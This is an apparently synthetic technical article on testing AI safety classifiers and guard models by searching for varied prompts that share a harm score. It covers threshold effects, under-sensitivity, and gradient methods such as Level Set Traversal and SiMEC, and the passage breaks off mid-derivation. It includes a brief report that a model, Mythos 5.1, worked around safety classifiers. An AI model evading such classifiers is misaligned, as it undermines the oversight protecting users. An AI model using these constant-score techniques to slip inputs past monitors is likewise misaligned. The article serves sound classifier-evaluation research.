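# Testing Safety Classifiers With Diverse Prompts That Receive the Same Score

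## Safety classifier scores and the prompts that share them

A safety classifier is a model that reads a text and returns a numerical score for how harmful it is. Companies that run chatbots and other AI systems can use classifiers to check a user's prompt before the main model answers, or the reply before the user sees it. Researchers also call these classifiers guard models or guardrails, and a classifier that watches a running system is called a monitor. The people who build and evaluate classifiers need to find the texts that a classifier scores wrongly. Many different texts receive the same score, even though some are more harmful than others. To find such errors, a tester can gather varied prompts with the same score and ask whether a careful person would have rated them alike.

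### From text to score to verdict

The last step of a typical classifier is simple arithmetic. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, trained three classifiers in which a language model first turns the whole prompt into a list of numbers, x. The classifier multiplies each number by a fixed weight, then adds up the products and a constant to get z = w·x + b. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts z into a score between 0 and 1. Prompts that score above a threshold count as unsafe, and the rest count as safe.

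Lowering the threshold makes a classifier catch more harmful texts but also wrongly flag more harmless ones. Kezins and colleagues tested their smallest kind of classifier, built on the older language model BERT, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. With a threshold of 0.48, it caught 86 of the harmful texts and wrongly flagged 6 harmless ones. With the same scores but a threshold of 0.13, chosen to catch all 100 harmful texts in the test, it wrongly flagged 59 harmless ones.

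Commercial services return more than one score. OpenAI's moderation service gives a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories of harm, plus an overall flag. It can check both prompts and replies. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, and warns that rules built on them may need recalibration when it upgrades the model. According to Microsoft's *Harm categories*, Azure AI Content Safety grades text in whole numbers from 0 to 7 for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. For many of the models Microsoft hosts, the default filter blocks text of medium severity or higher.

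Some recent designs have no single score. The guard model in *GLiGuard* (2026) makes several predictions, including the category of harm and whether the text tries to trick the main model, and fixed rules combine them into a verdict. The guard model in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) gives a reply a new score after every token (a word or piece of a word), and a rule applied to the sequence of scores determines when to stop the reply. Testers of such systems have to specify which number they are comparing before they can say that two texts have the same score.

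A safety classifier's verdict can determine which model answers a user. In 2026, Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its models Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. When a classifier on Fable 5 flags a biology question, the system passes the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would stop many legitimate users. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Retraining changes the scores, so texts that shared a score before an update may not share one after it. Anthropic also monitors its internal use of its models, and caught rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers.

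### Same score, nearly the same score, same verdict

A safety classifier gives each text x a score s(x). A **level set** contains every text with exactly the same score, s(x) = c. A **same-score family** is a collection of varied texts whose scores lie within a small stated distance ε of one value, so that |s(x) − c| ≤ ε. For example, a tester might gather 500 varied prompts that score between 0.29 and 0.31. The set of texts that share only a verdict is much larger than either. With a threshold of 0.5, texts that score 0.01 and 0.49 are both "safe", even though their scores are far apart.

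The distinction between a shared score and a shared verdict matters when a set contains both harmful and harmless texts. If a harmful text and a harmless text have exactly the same score, every threshold gets one of them wrong, so the fault lies in the scoring. If the harmless text scores 0.10 and the harmful one 0.45, a threshold of 0.5 labels both "safe", but a threshold of 0.3 would classify both correctly. Someone who treats a shared verdict as a shared score will report a defect in the model where there may only be a badly placed threshold.

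Most of what holds for level sets also holds for families, with two complications. First, around a threshold of 0.50, a family with a tolerance of 0.02 can include texts at 0.49 and 0.51, which receive opposite verdicts, so the tester has to check verdicts as well as scores. Second, the same tolerance in the score covers different ranges of the underlying sum z at different points on the scale. Because of the sigmoid, going from 0.50 to 0.51 takes a change of 0.04 in z, while going from 0.98 to 0.99 takes a change of 0.70. Two texts with similar scores near the top of the scale may therefore have very different sums. A stated tolerance is informative only if the tester also states whether it applies to the score or to the sum.

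Rounding can give inputs the same score even when the underlying model scored them differently. Microsoft lets customers ask for a shorter scale on which 0 and 1 both become 0, 2 and 3 both become 2, and so on, which merges eight level sets into four. OpenAI's service creates a level set by design. Several of its categories, including hate, work only on text, and an image sent without text scores 0 in those categories. A hateful picture and a landscape therefore both receive a hate score of exactly 0. OpenAI documents this, but a developer who overlooked it could mistake the zero for a judgment that the picture is harmless.

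### Why large families must exist

Counting the possible prompts and scores shows that some scores belong to enormous numbers of prompts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^10, or about 9.8 × 10^46, prompts of exactly ten tokens. A score stored as a 16-bit number can take at most 65,536 values. The average is therefore at least about 1.5 × 10^42 prompts per value, so at least one score belongs to more than 10^42 prompts.

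Greater precision does little to change this. A 32-bit score has about 4.3 billion possible values, so by the same division at least 10^37 prompts share one of them. With Microsoft's eight grades, more than 10^46 prompts share a grade. Most ten-token strings are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^20 were readable, some 16-bit score would still belong to more than 10^22 readable prompts. The argument shows that at least one score is crowded, but not which one, and other scores may have few prompts or none.

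The final step computes the score from a single weighted sum of the d numbers in the list x, so x can change in d − 1 independent directions without changing the score. Not every such change corresponds to a text that someone could write, but much of what the language model has encoded about a prompt can still vary without affecting the score.

A large family of prompts with the same score is not in itself evidence of a flaw in the classifier. An ideal classifier that returned 0 for every harmless text and 1 for every harmful one would make no errors, yet it would have only two level sets, both very large. A classifier should ignore many differences between texts. For example, a request for a soup recipe and a question about train times should score alike. Whether a family reveals a flaw depends on which meanings share the score.

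### Two kinds of error

A classifier can respond to differences it should ignore or miss ones that matter. As an example of the first error, *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) describes a guard model that rated two polite refusals very differently. *SameFact* (2026) provides a useful pattern for examples of the second. This benchmark has 300 matched pairs of situations in which an AI agent is about to take an action. The proposed action is the same within each pair, but exactly one safety-relevant fact differs, such as whether a record authorises the action. The under-sensitivity example in the table is an illustration based on this pattern.

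| Error | Definition | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Over-sensitivity | The score changes although the meaning relevant to harm has not | "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scores 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scores 0.41, on a scale where 1 is safest |
| Under-sensitivity, or excessive invariance | The score stays the same although the meaning relevant to harm has changed | An agent is about to send a file to a colleague, once with a record that authorises the transfer and once without, and both cases receive one score |

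Both errors can have the same cause. If the training data label every prompt with a certain alarming word as unsafe, a classifier can learn the word and ignore the prompt's purpose. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes this shortcut and a remedy, which is to train on pairs of prompts that share a topic and as much vocabulary as possible, but where one has a harmful intent and the other a legitimate one. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue more generally that classifiers judge the form of a message when they should judge what it does. In their constructed example, a message asks a child not to tell their mother about some chats, and the sender is either an unknown adult or an older sibling planning a surprise present. The wording is identical in both cases, so a classifier that sees only the message has to give them the same score.

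Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations, the system was worse than native speakers at telling harmful messages from harmless look-alikes, which is good evidence that the weakness is widespread. The evidence that over-flagging and missed harm affect the same communities is weaker. One system had its worst results for both errors in the same language, and the researchers describe the link between the two as largely an inference.

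### What Jacobsen and colleagues showed

The distinction testers now draw between the two errors owes much to work on images. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) begins with three nested sets of inputs. The smallest contains all inputs that produce the same activity at some inner layer of a network. The next contains all inputs with the same final scores for every class, which corresponds to a level set. The largest contains all inputs with the same winning class, which corresponds to a shared verdict.

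They then defined the errors against an "oracle", an ideal judge for which a human labeller usually stands in. A classifier is over-sensitive when a change to the input alters its decision but not the oracle's label, and under-sensitive when the change alters the oracle's label but not its decision. The same misclassified image can illustrate either error, depending on which image it is compared with. The decision changed when it should not have if the comparison is with a correctly classified image of the same true class, and failed to change when it should have if the comparison is with an image of the class that the network wrongly assigned.

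Demonstrating under-sensitivity requires finding inputs that share a score. Working backwards from a score is hard in ordinary networks because they discard information as they process an input. Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that runs in both directions, so that each image corresponds to one complete list of internal numbers and each list to one image. The network bases its decision on only a small part of that list, one number per class. The researchers combined these class numbers from one image with the unused numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. By construction, the resulting image has exactly the same class scores as the first image.

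The results looked like the second image. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Jacobsen and colleagues could combine almost any visible content with any set of scores. On ImageNet, all 1,000 class probabilities stayed the same while the object in the picture changed. The network's error rate was between those of two standard networks. Its first guess was wrong on 29.5% of ImageNet test images, compared with 30.4% for ResNet18 and 24.7% for the larger ResNet50. To check whether the reversible design caused the failure, they also tested a conventional network, ResNet152. They adjusted images step by step until their scores approximately matched those of a different picture, and found the same failure.

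A synthetic test showed especially clearly that an accurate network can ignore changes that should alter its predictions. The network had to tell which of two spheres in 100 dimensions a point lay on, one with a radius ten times that of the other. It reached 100% accuracy, yet the researchers could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its predictions.

Jacobsen and colleagues traced the problem to the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using more evidence once a few features suffice. They tested this by adding to each digit a single pixel whose position indicated the correct label. A conventional network made no errors with the pixel present, but its error rate rose to 73.8% when the pixel was removed. A new objective, which penalises a network for leaving class information in the numbers it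 doesn't use for classification, partly fixed the problem. It reduced the reversible network's error rate from 57.1% to 34.7%, and from 73.7% to 60.0% in a harder version with textured backgrounds.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to text. Pixels can change by tiny amounts but tokens cannot, and current guard models are not invertible (though another method, level set traversal, uses gradients to move along a constant score). The demonstrations also relied on artificial images, so they don't show how often such collisions occur among inputs that real users send. However, a text classifier can also have good accuracy on a test set and still be severely under-sensitive.

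Later work found that reducing one kind of error can increase the other. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) found that networks trained to withstand small changes to an image were more prone to under-sensitivity than networks without that training. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) measured the effect in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They took a digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any change within a set limit. They then altered images within that limit until people saw a different digit. The classifier agreed with the people on 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those the researchers altered by hand. The guarantee still held, but the classifier made errors by keeping its original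 answer after the digit had changed.

Similar results have appeared in models that handle language. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) reports on medical models that answer questions about X-ray images. The model that changed its answers least when questions were reworded (in 1.5% of cases) also had the highest share of cases (98.5%) in which its answers stayed the same but were not properly based on the image. The correlation between the two measures was −0.89 across ten combinations of model and dataset, a small sample. Pinneri and Louizos found a milder version of this problem in guard models, where one of their training methods made verdicts more stable mainly by pushing all scores towards "safe", and accuracy fell. A tester who measures only whether rewordings keep their score will therefore give good marks to a classifier that ignores what the prompts say.

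### Blind spots, red-teaming and the question

A blind spot is a group of related inputs that the classifier misjudges. A single wrong verdict does not count, because it reveals little about how the classifier handles other texts. *HaloGuard 2.0* gives a clear example. A rule that stops a reply only after a long run of high scores can never stop a harmful answer of one to three tokens. Such answers are rare in most test collections, so the problem barely affects F1, the usual summary score, which combines missed harm and false alarms. Specialist language can also create blind spots. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites the word "haircut", which in finance means a reduction in the value assigned to a risky asset. A general-purpose guard model may fail to flag a request for ways to hide large haircuts, even though the user is asking for help with misrepresentation.

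OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives a separate accuracy figure for each category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, where 1 is perfect. These figures show where the classifier is weak overall, but they can hide poor performance on a group as specific as financial jargon or three-token replies.

The established way to look for such groups is red-teaming, a deliberate search by people or programs for inputs that make a system fail. A known weakness is that it covers only the inputs somebody tried. Kezins and colleagues make this criticism, and their own data show how much a small test can miss. The threshold of 0.13 let no harmful text through in their test of 200, but when they ran their classifiers on 10,000 harmful texts they had collected for another purpose, some scored between 0.002 and 0.070. These examples came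 from a public dataset, and finding them required only more labelled text.

A tester can instead search within a score, holding it roughly constant while varying the content as widely as possible. The tester then checks the resulting prompts against a reference judgment, meaning a label from people or a trusted model. The aim is to find attacks that nobody would have thought to try. A red team has good reason to repeat a trick that works, but this method requires the tester to keep looking for different kinds of text.

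A remark by Tramèr and colleagues contains the core of a serious objection to same-score search. If two texts need only share a verdict, then any ordinary mistake counts as under-sensitivity, since one can pair it with any correctly classified text that received the same verdict. Requiring the same score leaves fewer texts to pair it with, but the mistake exists without the pairing. Whenever a harmful and a harmless text share a score, one of them has the wrong verdict, and a direct search for wrong verdicts could in principle have found it. Same-score search therefore cannot find a class of errors that red-teaming is unable to find. Its advantage, if it has one, must lie in which errors it finds for a given amount of effort and in how readily those errors group into blind spots. Whether it finds blind spots that a search for failures misses is an empirical question.

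## Following a constant score with gradients

A tester can produce varied inputs with the same score by starting from one input and making changes whose effects on the score cancel out. Finding these changes requires the classifier's internal weights, which its owner has but an outside customer usually doesn't. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, where an input is a long list of pixel values. Jacobsen and colleagues had to build a reversible network to find images with exactly matching scores, but a tester can use gradients to search for such images in almost any network.

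### Linear classifiers

The simplest case is a classifier whose score depends only on the weighted sum z = w·x + b. Moving the input x by v changes z by w·v, so the score stays the same whenever w·v = 0, that is, when v is perpendicular to the weight vector w. For example, if w = (3, 4), a move of (4, −3) changes z by 12 − 12 = 0. Any multiple of that move, such as (400, −300), also leaves z unchanged.

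The moves v that satisfy w·v = 0 form the **null space** of w. If the input has d numbers, v has d unknowns, and this single equation leaves d − 1 independent directions. Each level set is flat and perpendicular to w. It is a line if the input has two numbers and a plane if it has three.

A layer with several outputs adds one equation per output. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that a linear layer with n inputs and m outputs usually leaves n − m directions in which the input can change without affecting the output, when n is larger than m. They altered small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset along such directions. Even their largest changes moved the network's output by about 10^−14, which is rounding error. Random noise of the same sizes moved the output by 0.12 to 5.0.

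A deep network can have a null space too, because later layers cannot recover what the first layer discards. Li and Short (2024), in *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography*, trained a digit classifier whose first layer reduces 784 pixels to 32 numbers, so changes in 752 directions never affect the result. They combined the part of one digit's image that the network uses with the part of another's that it ignores. The combined image looks like the second digit to a person, but the network confidently classifies it as the first.

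Many networks have no such space. Li and Short calculate that image networks usually have none if their first layer slides small filters over the picture and keeps its size. *What Your Model Threw Away and Why You'll Want It Back* (Bradshaw, 2026) distinguishes changes that a model ignores at every input from changes that it ignores at one input. A model may have none of the first kind, but at almost any input, a smooth model with one score must ignore a set of changes with at least d − 1 dimensions. These null directions differ from one input to the next, so a tester has to recalculate them after every step.

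### Why the gradient is perpendicular to the level set

The gradient of a score is a list of d numbers, one for each number in the input. Each gives how fast the score changes as the corresponding input number increases. For z = w·x + b, the gradient is w at every input, but in a deep network it varies with the input.

Suppose an input travels along a path γ(t) that stays inside one level set. The score s is constant along the path, so its rate of change is zero. By the chain rule, that rate is the product of the gradient and the direction of travel:

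∇s(γ(t)) · γ′(t) = 0

Every direction of travel within the level set is therefore perpendicular to the gradient. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) uses this argument and also proves that a level set on which the gradient is never zero is a smooth surface with d − 1 dimensions. A tester who holds several scores constant, such as one for each category of harm, loses at most one more direction per extra score.

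A straight step perpendicular to the gradient leaves a curved level set, so it preserves the score only to first order. For example, the level sets of f(a, b) = a² + b² are circles. At the point (1.5, 2), the function's value is 6.25 and its gradient is (3, 4). The move (0.32, −0.24) is perpendicular to the gradient, but it raises the value to 6.41, an error of 0.16. A move one tenth as long, (0.032, −0.024), gives 6.2516, an error of 0.0016, which is one hundredth as large.

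Bradshaw removes the remaining error with Newton's method, measuring the gap between the new score and the old one and stepping along the gradient by the amount that should close it. In the example, one correction reduces the error from 0.16 to 0.001. Bradshaw estimates that three to five corrections are enough in practice, and that finding one changed input with the same score takes roughly ten runs of the model.

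### Level Set Traversal

Knowing which directions preserve a score does not tell a tester which of them lead somewhere interesting. Level Set Traversal, the algorithm of Balasubramanian and colleagues, uses a second image to choose. It starts from a source image that the model classifies correctly, such as a goose, and moves towards a target image from another class, such as a terrier. Along the way it tries to preserve the model's confidence that the picture shows a goose. That confidence is a probability between 0 and 1 and plays the part of the score. Each round has four steps:

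1. Subtract the current image from the target to get the difference Δ, and compute the gradient g of the model's loss for the source class. The loss is the negative logarithm of the confidence, so it rises as the confidence falls.
2. Remove the part of Δ that is parallel to g. What remains is Δ − (g·Δ / ‖g‖²)g.
3. Move the image by a small fraction η of the remainder. Add a small correction in the direction opposite to g, which raises the confidence again, and limit this correction to ε per pixel.
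4. Check the confidence. If it is more than δ below that of the source image, stop and return the previous image. Otherwise begin another round, up to a fixed maximum.

For example, if the gradient is (3, 4) and the difference to the target is (5, 0), then g·Δ is 15 and ‖g‖² is 25, so the part of the difference parallel to the gradient is 0.6 × (3, 4) = (1.8, 2.4). Subtracting it from (5, 0) leaves (3.2, −2.4), which is perpendicular to the gradient because 3 × 3.2 − 4 × 2.4 = 0. With η = 0.01, the value used in the ImageNet experiments, the move is (0.032, −0.024), the shorter of the two moves in the circle example.

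In two dimensions, removing the parallel part slows progress a lot. The target lay directly to the right, and the permitted move slopes away from it. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so giving up one direction usually slows progress very little. With pixel values between 0 and 1, Balasubramanian and colleagues measured an average gap of 0.141 after 100 rounds, 0.052 after 200 and 0.019 after 300, a fall to about 37% each time. An unrestricted walk that covered 1% of the remaining distance in each round would shrink the gap at about the same rate, so keeping the confidence high hardly slowed the walk.

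The correction in the third step is small but important. Without it, the final images were on average 0.093 from their targets, compared with 0.008 with the standard setting of ε = 0.002. Even a correction limited to 0.0002 per pixel was enough to remove this difference. Without any correction, small second-order errors probably accumulate until the stopping rule ends the run.

Despite its name, the algorithm does not stay on a level set. At the standard setting of δ = 0.2, it lets the confidence fall by up to 0.2 but sets no limit on how far it can rise, and the correction always pushes it upwards. The result is closer to a same-score family with a loose, one-sided tolerance. In a safety classifier, a fall of 0.2 could easily cross the threshold. A tester who needs a narrow family could replace the correction with Bradshaw's, which returns the score to its starting value whether it has risen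 or fallen.

### The ImageNet experiment

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested mainly ResNet-50, using about 1,000 source images from ImageNet and five random targets from other classes for each. They ran the traversal for up to 400 rounds, which took about four times as long as a standard 100-step attack on the same network. The final images were almost identical to their targets, with a structural similarity of 0.990, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers did not ask people to label these images, so their statement that a person would see the target rests on similarity measures and their own inspection.

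They then mixed each source image with its final image in varying proportions, which traces a straight line between the two. The model's average confidence in the source class was 0.96 along these lines, compared with 0.99 for the source images. The high-confidence region therefore has a star-like shape, with the source at the centre and straight arms that reach towards images of other classes. Confidence drops quickly just beyond the final image at the end of each arm.

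Ordinary adversarial examples behave differently. An adversarial example is an input changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a model give the wrong answer. The researchers slightly altered images so that a normal ResNet-50 assigned each one to the class of a second image, then measured the model's confidence along a straight line between the two. Across 1,000 such pairs, confidence in the shared class was high at both ends but fell almost to zero in between.

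The traversal's final images are nevertheless adversarial examples, since each is almost identical to its target but the model assigns it to another class. Researchers already knew that normal networks misclassify images very close to photographs they classify correctly. The new finding was that the model's confidence stays high along the whole line from the source to these misclassified images.

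Later work narrows the contrast between real photographs and adversarial examples. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of images that the network GoogLeNet assigns to the same class. When the loss rose along the straight line between two images, they adjusted the worst point until its loss was low, then drew a bent path through it. This easily connected pairs of real photographs. It also connected real photographs to adversarial examples, but only after repeated adjustments. The average peak loss on the straight line was 5.82 for pairs with an adversarial example and 2.27 for real pairs, or confidences of about 0.003 and 0.10. Adversarial examples are therefore harder to reach in a straight line, but they do not sit in isolated regions.

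Vrabel and colleagues also found such paths in untrained networks with random weights. They conjecture that connected regions are a general property of very high-dimensional spaces. If so, a tester who finds a path of similar scores between two inputs can infer little from it about what the classifier learned in training. The evidence of a fault is that the inputs differ in meaning but receive similar scores.

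### Why training against small changes can enlarge families

The standard defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which developers alter the training images within a fixed limit and teach the model to give the original answers. Other methods prove that no change within the limit can alter the model's answer. Both approaches keep the answer constant in a zone around each training image, which is desirable only if every image in the zone has the same meaning.

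Distance between pixel values doesn't reliably measure change in meaning. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. In an ImageNet photograph, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, and the change had the same measured size as random noise that left the bird recognisable. Any fixed limit on distance therefore risks one of the two errors. A model trained with a small limit may still change its answer after a harmless alteration, while a large limit includes images of other things and so teaches the model to ignore the difference. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance without this problem is as hard as solving the classification task.

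Jacobsen gives the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same answer for every input. No change to an input alters its answer, and its only level set contains every input. In a linear model, however, the strongest response to a change and the number of input directions that don't affect the output can vary independently, so the trade-off is not mathematically necessary. The problem comes from requiring stability over the wrong set of changes.

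In the digit experiment of Tramèr and colleagues, a model with a certified accuracy of 87% agreed with people on only 60% of altered digits. For each digit, a program found the closest example of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it within the certified limit. The model kept the original label on 96% of these altered images, including many that people now read as a different digit. At least 70% of labellers agreed on a new digit for 88% of the images edited by hand, compared with 37% of those altered by the program. This helps explain why the model agreed with people far less often on the hand-edited images.

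With a smaller limit, an undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the images that they now labelled differently, and an adversarially trained one agreed on none. Under-sensitivity was already serious in the undefended network and worse in the adversarially trained one.

Tramèr and colleagues checked only whether the predicted digit stayed the same, so these experiments concern shared verdicts. Balasubramanian and colleagues came closer to measuring shared scores. They took a source image and two of its final images as the corners of a triangle, and recorded the model's confidence in the source class for 66 evenly spaced mixtures of the three. They tested normal and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and of DeiT-S, a transformer model for images.

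| Model | Confidence at source | Average on straight paths | Average over triangles | Perceptual distance to target (0 = identical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.002 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.057 |
| DeiT-S, normal | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.024 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.219 |

Adversarial training may have enlarged ResNet-50's region of high confidence, but about half of the rise from 0.56 to 0.83 could be due to a difference in how close the traversal got to its targets. It did not get as close in the trained model, so its triangles covered an easier region. When the researchers stopped the traversal of the normal ResNet-50 after 200 rounds, its final images were about as far from their targets as those of the trained model, and its triangle average was 0.70.

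DeiT-S did not show the effect. Its triangle average fell from 0.68 to 0.59 after adversarial training, and was about 80% of the source confidence in both versions. In the slides for *Exploring Blind Spots of Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained models are significantly more under-sensitive, but their ImageNet data support this for only one of two architectures.

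### Repeats and counter-evidence

*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) repeated the digit comparison with its own network, on the same images that Tramèr and colleagues had edited by hand. The network's agreement with people on altered digits fell from 80.0% to 57.9% after adversarial training. Training on both kinds of altered digit at once gave a better balance. Agreement with people was 71.0%, and accuracy under small changes was 79.0%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary adversarial training.

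The same study found that the labels from the image-altering program were unreliable. When Rauter and colleagues retrained a normal network with those labels, its accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%. With labels from ten human volunteers, it dropped only to 95.0%.

The problem with fixed limits also arises with images other than digits. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used adversarially trained networks to find small changes to images that strongly altered which category people saw. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a CIFAR-10 model that withstood a standard set of attacks on 73.71% of images. People also failed to classify many of the images the model got wrong. To score much higher on this test, a model would have to report objects that people can no longer recognise in the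 picture.

Other evidence points the opposite way. Just before its decision, a network computes a number for each class. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Engstrom and colleagues showing that, in adversarially trained networks, it was hard to find two images that people label differently but that produce nearly the same numbers. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises a related study by Feather and colleagues, who generated images to match a network's internal activity for a real photograph and asked people to classify them. Images matched at deep layers looked like noise. Adversarial training reduced the mismatch with human perception more than any other method, but did not eliminate it.

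*Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) found that using different loss functions to generate matching inputs can lead to very different conclusions about the same question. There is therefore strong evidence that adversarial training enlarges families of inputs that share a verdict within a fixed pixel distance, but it is unsettled whether it enlarges families that share a score.

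### From pixels to words

The trade-off between the two errors also appears in text classifiers. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then made the models more robust to synonym swaps, which should leave the answer unchanged. In BERT, the success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%. But both models became more vulnerable to antonym attacks, which swap in a word of opposite meaning that should change the answer, and succeed when the model keeps its original answer. The success rate of these attacks rose from 56% to 63% in BERT and from 56% to 67% in RoBERTa.

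Training BERT with both kinds of swap reduced both errors compared with normal training, to about 26% for synonyms and 34% for antonyms, with no loss of accuracy. The researchers also tried a dataset of toxic comments, their closest task to safety classification. They dropped this dataset from their results because attacks that added toxic words almost always succeeded, leaving no trade-off to measure.

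The traversal itself is harder to apply to text because it depends on hundreds of tiny moves, which tokens do not allow. A tester can make such moves in the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent tokens, but the resulting point may not correspond to any text. Also, Balasubramanian and colleagues tested image models that choose among ten or 1,000 classes. These are an older kind of system, quite different from a guard model built on a large language model.

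Even for images, many of the inputs found this way would never arise naturally. Vrabel and colleagues describe the traversal's final images as pathological samples from outside the model's training distribution. A camera is unlikely to produce a terrier photograph with an invisible pattern that makes a network classify it as a goose.

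## Turning constant-score directions into readable text

A language model uses a fixed table to convert each token of a prompt into a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. A tester can change these vectors smoothly while keeping the score constant, but a table with 50,000 rows contains only 50,000 vectors, and almost none of the points between them correspond to a token.

### The gap between vectors and text

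A null direction can be an unreliable guide even to the nearest token, because a direction that has no effect at the original prompt can have a large one before it reaches another token. In *Prompt Geometry*, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) took 200 messages to a fictional bank's chatbot and made 50 versions of each by replacing one token with a close neighbour. They then measured how each replacement changed two small language models' predictions for the first token of the reply. Around the midpoint between the old token's vector and the new one's, GPT-2 was typically about four times as sensitive to further movement as at either end, and Qwen3-0.6B about 1.6 times.

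For Qwen3, sensitivity at the original message barely helped predict which replacements had large effects. Its rank correlation with the actual effects was 0.22, compared with 0.21 for the distance between the vectors and 0.90 for sensitivity added up along the whole path. In the message "someone stole my card can you shut it down", replacing "you" with "Vous" made the model answer in French. This replacement had the largest effect of the 50 but ranked only 26th by sensitivity at the original message.

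Reading vectors back as words is also unreliable. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tuned vectors to make GPT-2 perform tasks such as judging film reviews, while keeping the vectors' nearest tokens close to an unrelated text. In four of the five tasks, the nearest tokens overlapped with that text by at least 94% on average, and accuracy fell by 2% or less. Vectors with a given harm score may likewise decode to a sentence that the classifier scores quite differently when the tester enters it as ordinary text.

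### How SiMEC follows a constant output

Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2024) tried to turn constant-score directions into readable text with an algorithm called SiMEC (Singular Metric Equivalence Class), described in *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*. SiMEC relies on the Jacobian J, a table with one row per output and one column per input number. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes as that input number increases, so a small change v to the input changes the outputs by about Jv.

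The **pullback metric** is the matrix g = JᵀJ. It measures a move in the input by the change it causes in the output. The length of v becomes √(vᵀgv), which equals ‖Jv‖. As *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces* (2026) explains, directions that J reduces to zero have zero length under this metric. They are the eigenvectors of g with eigenvalue zero. (An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor.)

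For example, the linear score with weights (3, 4) has the single-row Jacobian (3, 4), so g has the rows (9, 12) and (12, 16). Multiplying g by (3, 4) gives (75, 100), so (3, 4) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 25. Multiplying g by (4, −3) gives (0, 0), so (4, −3) is a null direction.

SiMEC uses these directions as follows:

1. Convert the prompt into vectors and choose which tokens may change.
2. Compute g at the current point and find its eigenvectors.
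3. Pick one of the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero at random, and move along it by a distance δ. The default is δ = 1/√λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue.
4. Repeat the second and third steps a set number of times.
5. Limit the resulting numbers to the range found in real inputs, then decode them into tokens.

Benfenati and colleagues decode with a version of BERT trained to fill in missing words. It predicts likely tokens for each changed position, and the researchers insert these into the original sentence.

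The random choice in the third step keeps the search manageable. In *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III*, Benfenati and Marta (2024) consider digit images with 784 pixels and 774 null directions. They calculate that branching along every null direction for ten rounds would produce 2^7,740 images, so they take one random step per round instead. A path can also leave the region where the training data lie, a problem that *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021) raised with an earlier form of the algorithm. The range limit in the fifth step addresses this problem.

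A companion algorithm, SiMExp (Singular Metric Exploration), is meant to change the output. It moves along eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues, and its default step is twice as long as SiMEC's. In the linear example, it would move along (3, 4). A tester could use SiMEC to explore one family and SiMExp to reach a family with another score.

SiMEC has no step that restores the score, so its errors can accumulate. In the circle example, a² + b², one default step from (1.5, 2) raises the value from 6.25 to 6.29, and 1,000 steps raise it to about 23. The errors in this example all have the same sign, which need not be true in a network, but the default step is also long. For a score between 0 and 1, a step of that length in the most sensitive direction would change the score by 1 if it kept changing at its initial rate. Benfenati and colleagues recommend small steps, although these slow exploration.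 Adding Bradshaw's correction would let a tester control the drift.

### A single score needs only its gradient

When a classifier returns one score s, its Jacobian has one row, the gradient ∇s, and the pullback metric is g = ∇s∇sᵀ. For any move v,

gv = (∇s · v)∇s

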